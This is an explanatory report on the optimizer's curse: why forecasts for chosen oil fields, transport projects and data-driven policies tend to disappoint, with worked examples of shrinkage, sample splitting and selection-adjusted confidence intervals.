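Norway's production forecasts show no sign of lasting improvement. Bratvold and his coauthors found an average shortfall of about 50% for fields approved in 1996, almost none for those approved around 2008, and about 50% again by 2017. The newest fields had only one to three years of production, which may exaggerate their shortfall. Over the same years, the number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew more than sixfold.

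One reason may be that the results rarely reach the people who make the forecasts. Citron reports a 2015 survey in which 37 of 48 company review teams said they regularly reviewed wells after drilling. About half of those shared the compiled results with management each year, and only 40% shared them with the exploration staff. A 2019 survey of 36 companies again found that technical staff did not always see the results.

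A team whose estimates have been 30% too high can earn a reward for accurate totals by cutting every estimate by one fixed percentage, which leaves its ranking of the prospects no better than before. Milkov therefore also checked how well the companies in Mexico had ranked their prospects by size, using a score that is 1 for exactly the right order and 0 for an order no better than chance. Their total was within 11% of the forecast, but they scored about 0.2, which means they ranked the prospects only a little better than chance.

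## Telling biased forecasts apart from selection

A company whose projects keep falling short may have forecasters who overestimate everything. It may also have good forecasters and a habit of approving the projects they happen to overestimate. To separate the two causes, write each estimate as the option's true value, plus a bias b that all the estimates share, plus a random error ε that averages zero:

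V_i = μ_i + b + ε_i

The shared bias raises every estimate equally, so it has no effect on which one is highest. Expected disappointment on the chosen option is therefore

E[V_i − μ_i | i is chosen] = b + E[ε_i | i is chosen]

Suppose a company picks one of five equally good projects using forecasts that are biased upward by $10 million and also have independent, normal random errors with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, or about $23 million, so the chosen project should fall short of its forecast by about $33 million on average. A post-audit measures only this total. The average shortfall would be the same if the forecasts were unbiased with a standard deviation of about $29 million, or if they had no random error but were all $33 million too high.

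### The case for selection

Brown (1974) called the bias in revenue estimates "apparent". As Rasmusen summarizes the argument, which Smidt (1979) also made, forecasts for adopted projects look too optimistic because companies reject projects with low forecasts. Miller (1978, 1987) argued that uncertainty itself causes the bias, and used examples to suggest that managers should be more reluctant to adopt new projects to allow for it. Kettunen et al. (2017) apply the point to whole portfolios, where the chosen projects' estimates tend to add up to more than the projects deliver.

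Petroleum engineers disagree about how much this matters. Chen and Dyer stated their view in the title of a 2009 paper, *Inevitable Disappointment in Projects Selected Based on Forecasts*. A year earlier, Begg and Bratvold had simulated the effect on oil and gas portfolios. They found that it may be smaller than people had thought and that other biases may be much larger, according to Alarfaj's *Measuring and Improving the Reliability of Probabilistic Assessments in Petroleum Engineering* (2018). Bratvold later co-wrote the audits of Norwegian oil fields, which attribute the shortfalls to optimism and overconfidence.

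Alarfaj also describes a 2014 model by McVay and Dossary in which moderate optimism and overconfidence left portfolios worth 30–35% less than estimated. These simulations show what a given amount of bias or noise would do, but the modelers have to choose the amounts. Selection will look minor in any simulated portfolio whose best projects are much better than the rest.

### The case for optimism and misstatement

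Optimistic planners overrate the chance of success and overlook some of the things that could go wrong. *Anchoring*, the habit of staying too close to a starting figure, can also make forecasts too optimistic. A planner who starts from a schedule without setbacks and then adds time for trouble often adds too little. Promoters may also understate costs on purpose, since officials are more likely to approve a project that looks cheap.

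A survey and a review both suggest that project forecasts are biased, but the officers surveyed and the studies reviewed could compare forecasts with results only for projects that went ahead, so neither source can easily rule out selection. In the survey, conducted by Pruitt and Gitman in 1987 and cited by Rasmusen, 80% of financial officers at large American companies thought that revenue forecasts for new projects were overstated. When asked why, 37% said the overstatement was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. Linder reviewed 35 studies of capital project forecasts published between 1954 and 2002 and concluded that over-optimism appeared to be a real problem.

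Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued in 2002 that deliberate misstatement best explained cost overruns in transport projects. They reasoned that technical errors should average about zero and shrink as methods improve, and that optimism should fade as planners learn from experience, yet overruns had stayed about the same for 70 years. Flyvbjerg has continued to blame both optimism and deliberate misstatement. HPAC's *‘Majority of Forecasters Are Fools or Liars,’ Project-Management Expert Says in Paper* reports the view that some forecasters are honestly overoptimistic while others mislead to get their projects funded. Flyvbjerg's more recent papers give optimism the main role, according to Eliasson's *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024).

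The 2002 argument has a gap. Honest errors should average zero across all the forecasts planners make, but not necessarily across the projects governments chose to build, which are the ones the study covered. Selection could also keep overruns steady for 70 years if forecasts stayed equally noisy and projects kept competing for money.

### Deception or selection?

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) set out this objection formally in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. They assume that forecasts are right on average across all candidates and that a higher forecast makes approval more likely. Officials may also have other motives, which they treat as random. In their model, approved projects still fall short of their forecasts on average, and the shortfall grows as officials become more selective.

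Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect could be, using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects' costs overran by about 15% and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to about 30%. Published studies report average cost overruns of zero to 50%, so selection alone could explain overruns of a realistic size.

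The simulation picks projects strictly by their estimated ratios, but studies of real governments have reached different conclusions about whether these ratios influence decisions at all. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that estimated cost nearly always matters, and that officials drop many ideas before anyone publishes a forecast. This early screening can bias the published forecasts only if those forecasts repeat some of the errors in the first rough guesses. That seems likely, but nobody has measured how much of the error the forecasts repeat.

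Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but cannot refute his conclusion. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, but deny that an average overrun proves it.

### Tests that could separate the two

The most direct test would compare forecasts with outcomes for every candidate. In the five-project example, the estimates would be $10 million too high on average across all five projects and $33 million too high for the chosen one. Eliasson and Fosgerau had to use simulations because they had no outcomes for rejected projects. Offshore oil leases are an exception, since a rival may drill the tract that a company fails to win. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter could therefore measure the adverse selection effect on wildcat tracts. Their result is good evidence of selection, but rival bidders did part of the selecting.

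A second test is whether the shortfall grows with the number of candidates and the noise in their estimates. The next table gives the expected shortfall, in millions of dollars, for equally good projects whose forecasts have a bias of $10 million.

| Number of candidates | Error of $10 million | Error of $20 million | Error of $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 21 | 33 |
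| 5 | 22 | 33 | 57 |
| 20 | 29 | 47 | 85 |

If a constant bias were the only cause, every figure would be $33 million. Deliberate misstatement is harder to rule out this way. Promoters have more reason to exaggerate when they face more competition, and they can hide an exaggeration more easily among noisy estimates, so misstatement could produce much the same pattern as selection.

Nesvold and Bratvold ran an indirect version of the noise test on 71 Norwegian oil fields. They tried to predict each field's shortfall from 16 features, including the number of appraisal wells relative to the field's area and the number of flow tests relative to its expected volume of oil. Estimates should have been noisier for fields with relatively few wells and tests, so if selection caused the shortfalls, those fields should have fallen further short. None of the statistical models had any predictive power.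 This is some evidence against selection as the main cause, though 71 fields is a small sample and companies may test most where the geology is hardest to understand.

Researchers can also look at projects that went ahead for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. If the law requires a city to replace a bridge whatever it costs, a high estimate cannot stop the project, and the average error over many such cases measures the bias alone. Eliasson's Swedish data nearly meet this condition. Once a project enters the national plan, the government rarely cancels it, so later cost estimates have little effect on what gets built. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs exceeded the estimates made at the go-ahead by only 4% on average. The errors had a standard deviation of 22%, so strict selection at that stage would probably have produced a larger overrun.

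This suggests that the late estimates had little bias, although managers treat an estimate as a budget and may design the project to fit it. The early estimates were much worse. Project costs rose by almost 60% on average between first entering the plan and being ready to start, even after adjusting for rising construction prices. Selection may explain part of this, because the early estimates effectively determine which projects go ahead. But planners also enlarge projects, and landowners and local governments can demand expensive additions once they know that a project will not be cancelled.

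The cost changes of individual projects suggest another cause. Half of the projects' costs rose by 20% or less, the most common change was close to zero, and a minority of projects became far more expensive. A constant bias would have shifted all of them. Eliasson suggests that planners had estimated the most likely cost instead of the average. If a tunnel has an 80% chance of costing $100 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million, the most likely cost is $100 million but the average is $140 million. Planners who always report the most likely cost for such projects will see average overruns of 40%, even without optimism, deception or selection.

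Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that needs data only on completed projects. If selection contributes to the overestimates, they should be smaller for projects that turned out better. The table shows the earlier example, in which a company approves every project with an estimated value above zero and the errors have a standard deviation of $10 million, and a second case in which all the estimates are also biased upwards by $5 million.

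| True value of the approved project | Average overestimate, no bias | Average overestimate, bias of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| −$10 million | $15.3 million | $16.4 million |
| $0 | $8.0 million | $10.1 million |
| $10 million | $2.9 million | $6.4 million |
| $20 million | $0.6 million | $5.2 million |

The effects of bias and selection don't simply add up here, because bias also helps more projects over the hurdle. But excellent projects would pass without it, so nearly all of their overestimate is bias. However, an audit observes outcomes instead of true values. Projects with good outcomes were often lucky, and luck makes their forecasts look too low even if there was no selection. The test therefore works best where luck has little effect on outcomes after approval.

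Some of the audit results don't fit either account in its simplest form. Oil companies have tended to underestimate their chance of finding oil while overestimating the size of the finds, but selecting the most promising prospects should inflate both estimates, as should general optimism. New roads have carried more traffic than forecast, although promoters had an incentive to exaggerate the forecasts. Selection also can't explain why so many Norwegian fields produced more than the top of their forecast range, because it pushes outcomes towards the low end.

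### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A company can correct a constant bias by subtracting it from every forecast, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* recommends *reference class forecasting*, which bases a forecast on the results of comparable projects. Planners often apply it by adding a standard percentage, or uplift, to estimated costs. Eliasson objects that an uplift can make budgets right on average without improving the choice among projects of the same type. An uplift can help in choosing between types. If rail projects overrun by 45% and roads by 20%, a railway estimated at $100 million will probably cost $145 million and a road estimated at $110 million will probably cost $132 million, so the road is cheaper despite its higher estimate.

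The correction for selection depends on how noisy the estimates are. Rasmusen gives an example in which a company's present policy earns 100, while new policies earn 90 on average with a standard deviation of 15. If the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 5, a new policy is worth adopting only if its estimate is at least 101. That threshold rises to 110 if the standard deviation of the errors is 15, and to 171 if it is 40. Rasmusen adds that a manager can arrive at such a rule for the wrong reason, for example by believing that staff grow attached to the projects they study. The manager may still learn to require a smaller margin from careful analysts.

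Deliberate misstatement is harder to correct, because forecasters can respond to the correction. If a board cuts every forecast by 30%, a promoter who wants the board to arrive at $100 million will submit $143 million. An honest forecast of $100 million is cut to $70 million, and the project may lose to a worse one. In Pruitt and Gitman's survey, 59% of respondents agreed that decision makers generally consider forecasts optimistic and adjust them, so promoters have good reason to expect a cut.

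Attempts to reduce overruns have had some success, but they don't show whether biased forecasts or selection caused the overruns. Eliasson cites research showing that overruns fell in Britain after the government introduced reference class forecasting, and fell sharply in Norway after outside experts began to check cost estimates. A larger budget reduces the measured overrun even if the government builds the same projects at the same cost. Outside experts may remove exaggeration, but they may also make the estimates less noisy, which would reduce the effect of selection. In Italy, large overruns occurred during construction even though the authorities had tended to overestimate how much money their projects would need. One explanation Eliasson offers is that generous reserves let contractors take advantage.

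Eliasson doubts that anyone can fully separate the causes and thinks it matters less than one might suppose, since the remedy in every case is to investigate more projects than the government can build and cancel those that turn out badly. This is good advice where planners can wait for better information and politicians are willing to cancel. But a company that has to choose now from the estimates it has still needs to know how much to reduce each one. If it subtracts $33 million from every estimate because its past choices fell short by that much, it penalizes a thoroughly studied project as heavily as a speculative one.

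## Correcting the estimate of a chosen option

A better correction reduces noisier estimates by more. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior for the option's true value.

Suppose the true values of comparable options follow a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation τ. An analyst's estimate V has a normal error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Given the estimate, the probability density of a true value μ is proportional to

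exp[−(μ − m)²/2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)²/2σ²]

The first factor reflects how common options worth μ are, and the second how likely the estimate V would be for such an option. Their product is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak, where

(V − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ²

Solving for μ gives the corrected value:

corrected value = wV + (1 − w)m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

*Shrinkage* corrects an estimate by moving it towards the average of comparable options. The weight w on the original estimate is close to 1 when the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when the errors are comparatively large.

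Suppose a company has to choose between two projects, and comparable projects are worth $50 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $100 million | $90 million |
| Standard deviation of the error | $40 million | $10 million |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrected value | $60 million | $82 million |

The company should choose B, although A has the higher estimate. A's estimate would have to exceed $210 million before A came out ahead.

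If both errors had a standard deviation of $20 million, both weights would be 0.5 and the corrected values would be $75 million and $70 million. With equal errors and a common prior, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the same average, so the order cannot change. The company would still choose A, but it would expect $75 million instead of $100 million.

### Why the corrected values do not disappoint on average

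An option's corrected value is its average true value given all the estimates. Those estimates also determine which option the company chooses, so for any set of estimates, the chosen option's true value equals its corrected value on average. The same therefore holds across all sets of estimates.

The proof shows that, if the prior and the error model are correct, the corrected estimates are unbiased given the original estimates, which the chooser knows, whereas the original estimates are unbiased given the true values, which nobody knows when choosing. This answers a reader who objected, in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online summary of Smith and Winkler's paper, that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. Van Zwet and Cator (2021) make the related point in *The significance filter, the winner's curse and the need to shrink*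 that guarantees such as unbiasedness hold only before anyone has seen the data.

The correction biases the estimate for a project of a given true value toward the prior average. If the prior average is $50 million and it gets the same weight as the original estimate, a project worth $90 million gets a corrected value of $70 million on average. Shrinkage underrates excellent projects and overrates poor ones, and these errors cancel only over many choices.

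The formula does not include the number of options either. More options produce more extreme estimates, but shrinkage also reduces extreme estimates by more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a short proof that the correction also improves the choices themselves. An option's corrected value is its average true value given the estimates, so no other way of using the same estimates can do better on average than choosing the option with the highest corrected value.

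### Where the prior comes from

If a company has records of similar projects, it can take the prior from them. Otherwise it can use a *hierarchical model*, which treats the options as draws from a common distribution and infers that distribution from the options' estimates. Smith and Winkler's version shrinks the estimates towards a weighted average of the mean the analyst expected beforehand and the mean of the estimates.

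Berman and colleagues use a simpler version, called *empirical Bayes*, that relies on the data alone. It estimates the variance of the true values by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates, which should be roughly the sum of the two. Suppose five projects have estimates of $20, $35, $50, $65 and $80 million, with errors that have a standard deviation of $15 million. The variance of the estimates is 562.5 and the error variance is 225, which leaves 337.5 for the true values. The weight is 337.5/562.5 = 0.6, so the top estimate falls from $80 million to $68 million. If the errors had a standard deviation of $25 million, their variance would be 625, more than the variance of the estimates. The method would then treat all the differences as noise and value every project at $50 million.

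With only a few options, this estimate of the spread is very noisy. Berman and colleagues also warn that the method can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest.

The guarantee of no expected disappointment fails if the prior or the error model is wrong. Suppose a company chooses among three projects whose true values average $50 million. Both the true values and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of $20 million. The chosen project is worth $62 million on average, but the company's forecast depends on the prior and error model it assumes.

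| Company's assumption | Average forecast for the chosen project | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $73.9 million | $12.0 million |
| Correct prior | $62.0 million | $0 |
| Prior standard deviation of $40 million | $69.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Prior standard deviation of $10 million | $54.8 million | −$7.2 million |
| Prior average of $70 million | $72.0 million | $10.0 million |

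*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* considers the third case typical, because people who are unsure about the prior tend to make it too wide. The correction then leaves some disappointment, which grows with the number of options. With 100 projects instead of three, the same mistake leaves an expected disappointment of about $21 million. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) also warns that Bayesian results may be especially sensitive to the prior after selection. It proposes letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments to reduce this sensitivity.

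The errors in the table are equal, so the company picks the same project in every row. When the errors differ, a wrong model can also lead to a worse choice. If the company in the first example believed A's error was as small as B's, it would correct A's estimate only to $90 million and choose A over B.

The company should subtract any shared bias before it shrinks the estimates, because the formula assumes that errors average zero. Post-audits can help estimate both the bias and the noise, though chance events after approval make the forecasts look noisier than they were.

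Correcting estimates is even harder when nobody knows which ones are noisy. A 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, cited in a comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, found that the top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. Suppose an estimate is equally likely to come from a careful team, with errors of $10 million, or a careless one, with errors of $40 million. With the same prior as for options A and B, an estimate of $95 million has a corrected value of about $67 million, but an estimate of $120 million has a corrected value of only $66 million because it almost certainly came from the careless team.

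This problem is acute when donors compare charities, because some estimates rest on randomized trials and others on guesses. The blogger titotal simulated the choice in *The best cause will disappoint you*. When speculative projects had errors four times as large as well-studied ones but were equally good on average, a speculative project ranked first 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects nearly doubled the number of lives saved. In a simpler case with equal errors, Smith and Winkler's formula removed the systematic overestimate, but titotal had set the spread of the true values and the errors, both of which are hard to estimate in practice.

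According to a summary of the post, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, but it applies some discounts that may partly serve the same purpose. For example, it multiplies its estimates for deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence may not replicate. GiveWell argued in 2011 that a formal calculation can rarely produce a reasonable adjustment, and that most people who try it adjust far too little.

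Ben-Haim proposes a method that needs no prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate is the most standard deviations above it. If the minimum is $60 million, A's estimate can be too high by one standard deviation and B's by three before the true value falls below the minimum, so the chooser picks B. The chooser picks A only if the minimum is above about $87 million. The method still requires the size of each option's typical error, and it doesn't forecast what the chosen option will be worth.

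### Simulating the bias and splitting the data

Gelman's 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu, written independently of Smith and Winkler's, deals with many two-way decisions, such as a doctor's choice between two treatments for each of several types of patient. Averaging the higher estimate for each type overestimates the value of the whole plan. Adding more types doesn't correct this, because each choice adds a bias in the same direction. In *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026), Gelman wrote that Smith and Winkler's paper was the better of the two and that both describe cases of one general principle.

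Gelman and his coauthors considered two remedies, a hierarchical model and the *parametric bootstrap*. In the bootstrap, the analyst treats the estimates as the true values, simulates new estimates around them, measures how much the highest simulated estimate exceeds the value assigned to that option, and subtracts this amount from the chosen option's original estimate. The method needs no prior, but it corrects too little when options are nearly equal, because noise makes them look further apart than they are. With two equal options and independent normal errors, it removes only about 71% of the overestimate on average.

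*Sample splitting* avoids the bias. A firm that has tested several web pages can choose the one that performs best with half of its visitors, then estimate that page's value from the other half. The errors in the second half don't affect the choice, so they still average zero for the chosen page.

The drawback is that the firm chooses with half the data. Suppose one page earns $1 more per visitor than another, spending varies between visitors with a standard deviation of $10, and 200 people see each page.

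| | All the data | Half to choose, half to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the worse page | 16% | 24% |
| Expected regret per visitor | 16 cents | 24 cents |
| Expected disappointment per visitor | 24 cents | 0 |

The firm's forecast is unbiased but less precise, and the firm loses 8 cents per visitor through worse choices. If it instead chose the winner from the full data and kept the estimate from the second half, the forecast would again be biased, because the second half would have influenced the choice.

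*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost precision. The firm repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. If different pages perform best in the two halves, however, the average mixes the values of both pages.

A company with only one estimate per project cannot split its estimates, but it could ask a second team to value the chosen project without seeing the first team's work. This costs less than valuing every project twice. The second estimate is unbiased only if the teams' errors are independent.

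### Confidence intervals that allow for selection

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals capture the true value of a chosen option less often than that, especially when there were many options. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops intervals and estimates that remain valid after selection, without using a prior or setting data aside.

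With two options, their *conditional* method works as follows:

1. Hold the loser's estimate fixed. The winner's estimate must lie above it, so the winner's possible estimates follow a bell curve with everything below that point cut off.
2. Find the true value for which the winner's actual estimate would be the median of this cut-off curve. This is the corrected estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.
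3. Find the true values that would put the actual estimate at the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

The correction is much larger when the runner-up came close. Suppose the winner's estimate is $62 million and the errors have a standard deviation of $10 million. If the runner-up's estimate is $30 million, the winner's corrected estimate is still $62 million. The corrected estimate falls to about $61 million with a runner-up at $45 million, and to $47 million with a runner-up at $58 million. A narrow win is weak evidence about the winner's value, and the confidence interval can become extremely long.

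One alternative is a *projection* interval, which is wide enough to cover every option at once. With ten independent options it extends 2.8 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. This is unnecessarily wide when one option is clearly best. Andrews and his coauthors therefore recommend a *hybrid* that uses the conditional method but limits the interval's length with a projection interval.

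"Inference on Winners" applies its methods to Karlan and List's experiment on matching donations to a charity. The corrected estimates for the best-performing treatment fell below the lower end of the ordinary confidence interval. The paper also examines the selection of US neighborhoods with high economic mobility, where researchers had used empirical Bayes. In simulations based on those data, empirical Bayes reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, because the usual version assumes that the true effects are normally distributed.

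These methods don't improve the choice, but they can help explain a disappointing result. Andrews and colleagues point out that comparing the corrected estimates with later outcomes can show whether selection alone accounts for the shortfall. If projects also fall short of their corrected estimates on average, the forecasts probably had some other bias.

### Which correction suits which case

Berman and colleagues compared these corrections in two sets of simulations and found that no method was best throughout. The first set simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They measured the difference between the treatments in standard deviations of individual outcomes. The second set was based on data from Optimizely, a platform for testing web pages, with up to ten versions of a page and 5,700 visitors. In that set, 82% of the versions had no effect.

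| Aim | Equal treatments | Difference of 0.2–0.5 | Difference of 0.8 or more | Optimizely simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased forecast for the chosen option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction | Cross-fitting |
| Smallest squared forecast error | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Shrinkage or no correction | No correction | Shrinkage, or bootstrap with more versions |
| Reliable 95% interval | Sample splitting | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | Ordinary interval | Hybrid or empirical likelihood |
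| Lowest regret | Any | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Berman and colleagues' own method, *empirical likelihood*, first tests whether the treatments are nearly tied, since ties require a wider interval. It then builds the interval from the data without assuming a normal distribution.

Judging methods by squared error favors different ones than judging them by bias, because squared error also penalizes imprecise forecasts. Cross-fitting is right on average, but any single forecast may be far off. When a firm is deciding whether to replace a well-tested page, a correction can make the estimated improvement so uncertain that the firm can't tell whether switching is worth the cost, even if the new page is better.

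The last row is consistent with the example of options A and B, where shrinkage led to a better choice. Berman and colleagues gave every treatment the same number of participants, so the estimates were about equally noisy and shrinkage had little chance to change their order. Their result therefore doesn't extend to a company comparing a thoroughly studied project with a speculative one.

Their main simulations also put shrinkage at a disadvantage by estimating the spread of true values from only two treatments. In the Optimizely simulation, shrinkage became more competitive at reducing bias as the number of versions grew. A firm with records of hundreds of earlier tests could estimate the spread much better than either simulation allowed.

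Companies that choose among oil fields or railways rarely have data they can split or resample, so shrinkage is usually the most practical correction. It is also the only one of these methods that can both move a well-studied project ahead of a speculative one and forecast its value. To use it, companies need a defensible figure for the error in each project's estimate. If they can't agree on one, they can try several and see whether the same project still ranks first.

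## When all the estimates come from one fitted model

The corrections so far assume that each option is appraised separately, with its own error, but many organizations now get all their estimates from one statistical model. A retailer can fit a model to past sales and use it to predict the profit from any price, including prices it has never charged. A hospital can do the same with treatments, and a resettlement agency with the towns where it places refugees.

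When one fitted model supplies all the estimates, the choice is often between *policies*, rules that assign a decision to each person according to that person's characteristics. An agency that places 1,000 refugees in 43 towns has 43 to the power of 1,000 possible assignments if each town can take any number of people, which is far too many to evaluate one by one. The model can score any of them, and an optimization program finds the one with the highest score. The analyst may then report that score as the expected benefit. Judging a policy by the outcomes that a fitted model predicts for it is called *model-based evaluation*.

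Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) that this practice can make large gains appear where none exist. The problem doesn't involve an auction, so it is a form of the optimizer's curse as this report uses the term.

### Errors on the decisions the policy picks

Let Q(x, t) be the true average outcome for people with characteristics x under decision t, and let R(x, t) be the model's error, its prediction minus Q(x, t). If a policy π assigns the decision π(x), then

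average predicted outcome = average true outcome + E[R(X, π(X))]

The last term, the bias, averages the model's error over the decisions the new policy would make, whereas the usual accuracy tests average it over decisions people made in the past.

Suppose half the refugees are nurses and half are drivers, and everyone has a 40% chance of finding work in either of two towns. The model wrongly predicts 45% for nurses in town A and 35% in town B, and the reverse for drivers. If the agency used to place people by tossing a coin, these errors cancel across its records, and the model's average prediction is the correct 40%. But the best policy according to the model sends every nurse to A and every driver to B. The model overestimates the chance of employment by 5 points for each of these placements, so it predicts 45% employment under this policy, while the true rate stays at 40%.

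If such errors come only from random noise in the data, an analyst can remove the bias by sample splitting, which means fitting a second model to fresh data and using it to evaluate the policy. Bastani and her coauthors focus mainly on errors that recur in every sample.

### A close fit and a worthless recommendation

Their first example has a single decision, a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at level 0 to 100 at level 0.99, then drops to 0 at level 1. The historical data cover all levels evenly and contain no noise, and there is an unlimited amount of them. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and the best-fitting slope is

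(1 + 0.99) × 100 / 2 = 99.5

The line keeps rising, so the model recommends level 1 and predicts an outcome of 99.5. The true outcome at level 1 is 0, whereas level 0.99 would have given 100.

This model is excellent by the usual measures. It explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, and its mean squared error over all levels is about 33. Over the first 99% of the range, the line is never off by more than 1.5. Nearly all of the squared error comes from the last 1%, which contains the level we would choose using the model.

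Sample splitting doesn't help, because a second sample would produce the same line. More data wouldn't help either, because the error comes from fitting a straight line to a relationship that isn't straight. Statisticians call this *misspecification*.

Few real outcomes drop as suddenly as this one, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, but they needed the sudden drop only because their example has a single variable. A model with dozens of variables has many more combinations of values that rarely occur in the data, and it could be badly wrong about some of them without much effect on its average error.

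### A bias that survives sample splitting

A more flexible model might avoid misspecification, but flexible models also fit noise. Analysts limit this with *regularization*, which typically adds a penalty for large coefficients. The second example shows that regularization can create a false gain even when the model can describe the truth and the historical decisions were random.

An agency places nearly everyone in town B and a few people, chosen at random, in town A. Each person has a score x, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The outcome is 10x plus noise in either town, so placement makes no difference. The analyst fits

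outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

where t is 1 for town B and 0 for town A. The correct coefficients are β₂ = 10 and zero for the other two.

Because t is 1 for almost everyone, x and tx are almost the same variable in the data, so any β₂ and β₃ that add up to 10 fit about equally well. *Ridge regression*, a common form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 100 for coefficients of 10 and 0 but only 50 for 5 and 5, so ridge regression splits the effect evenly.

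| Person's score | True average outcome in either town | Prediction for B | Prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| +1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The model's predictions for B are right, and nearly all the data come from B, so the model passes any test of overall accuracy. But it predicts that A is better than B for everyone with a negative score. If b is the true coefficient on x, the average false gain is b/(2√(2π)), which is about 2 when b is 10. Refitting the model to a second sample splits the coefficients in the same way, so it produces the same false gain.

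In the first example, the bad recommendation leaves the chooser 100 worse off. In the second, all placements are equally good, so the chooser is disappointed but has no regret.

The second bias also depends on having little data about A. If a fixed share of people went to A, a large enough sample would give the correct coefficients, so the proof lets that share shrink as the sample grows. Real data sets contain rare combinations, such as people from an unusual country of origin in a small town, but the amount of bias they cause will vary.

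Regularization is a form of shrinkage, which was a remedy for separate projects, but here it causes the problem because it shrinks the estimates towards the wrong value. Ridge regression pulls the predictions for A towards the overall average of zero, and so overestimates outcomes there for people with poor prospects. A more sensible target for a person with a score of −1 is the prediction for the same person in town B, which is −10. If the analyst had penalized only β₃, the difference between the towns, the model would have predicted almost no gain from moving anyone.

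### How common the practice is

Bastani and her coauthors searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal on quantitative decision-making, for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimize a decision and report an improvement. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 of the 53 used exactly the same model that had chosen the decision.

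Many papers gave no justification for this. Of the 53 papers, 25 cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited the stability of its results. Four fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data, the remedy that fails in the ridge example. Nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization.

The survey covers only papers from one journal that reported a gain in their abstracts, so other fields may do better or worse. It also doesn't measure how much any of the 53 papers overstated its results. A well-supported model could give a fairly accurate figure, but readers couldn't tell from the evidence these papers usually offered.

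### Refugee placements that could not help

In 2018 Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and other researchers proposed using machine learning to match refugees with places where they were likely to find work. According to Stanford HAI's *Using Machine Learning To Help Refugees Succeed* (2023), their method raised projected employment by roughly 40% in the United States and 75% in Switzerland. The team calculated these gains from its own models' predictions.

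Bastani and colleagues tested the calculation on artificial data that resembled the American data. They made each refugee's chance of employment the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the location. Suppose two people have figures of 60% and 20%, and two towns with one place each have figures of 50% and 30%. One assignment gives chances of 55% and 25%, and the other gives 45% and 35%, so the expected number of people in work is 0.8 either way. With every location full, no assignment could do better than any other.

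The researchers trained a model on 33,000 artificial refugees, used it to place another 1,000 among 43 locations, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. With boosted decision trees, the model type used in the 2018 study, model-based evaluation produced estimated gains of around 60%. Two other model types produced smaller false gains, but the ranking changed when the researchers altered the simulation.

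They also evaluated the policy with models fitted to resampled versions of the training data. This removed none of the bias for a penalized regression, some for boosted trees, and most for a variant of random forests.

The simulation shows that the method can estimate a large gain when there is none, so the reported gain is weak evidence by itself. Bastani and her coauthors say this doesn't prove that the real matching program is useless. The real gain could be large if some refugees do better in particular places, which the simulation ruled out by design.

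### Using only the records that match

*Inverse probability weighting* evaluates a policy without predicting outcomes. It uses only the people the agency placed where the new policy would have placed them, and gives more weight to those whose placements were less likely.

Suppose an agency assigned each of 1,000 refugees by lottery, with a 90% chance of town A and a 10% chance of town B. A new policy would send 500 of them to A and the other 500 to B.

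| Policy's choice | People | Already placed there | Found work | Weight | Estimated number in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 500 | 450 | 180 | 1/0.9 | 200 |
| Town B | 500 | 50 | 30 | 1/0.1 | 300 |

The estimated employment rate under the policy is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. Each of the 50 people in the second row stands in for ten, because the lottery sent only one in ten of that group to B. The method is right on average if the agency knows the lottery's probabilities and didn't use these people's outcomes to choose the policy. It fails if officials sent people to B for unrecorded reasons that also affect their chance of being employed.

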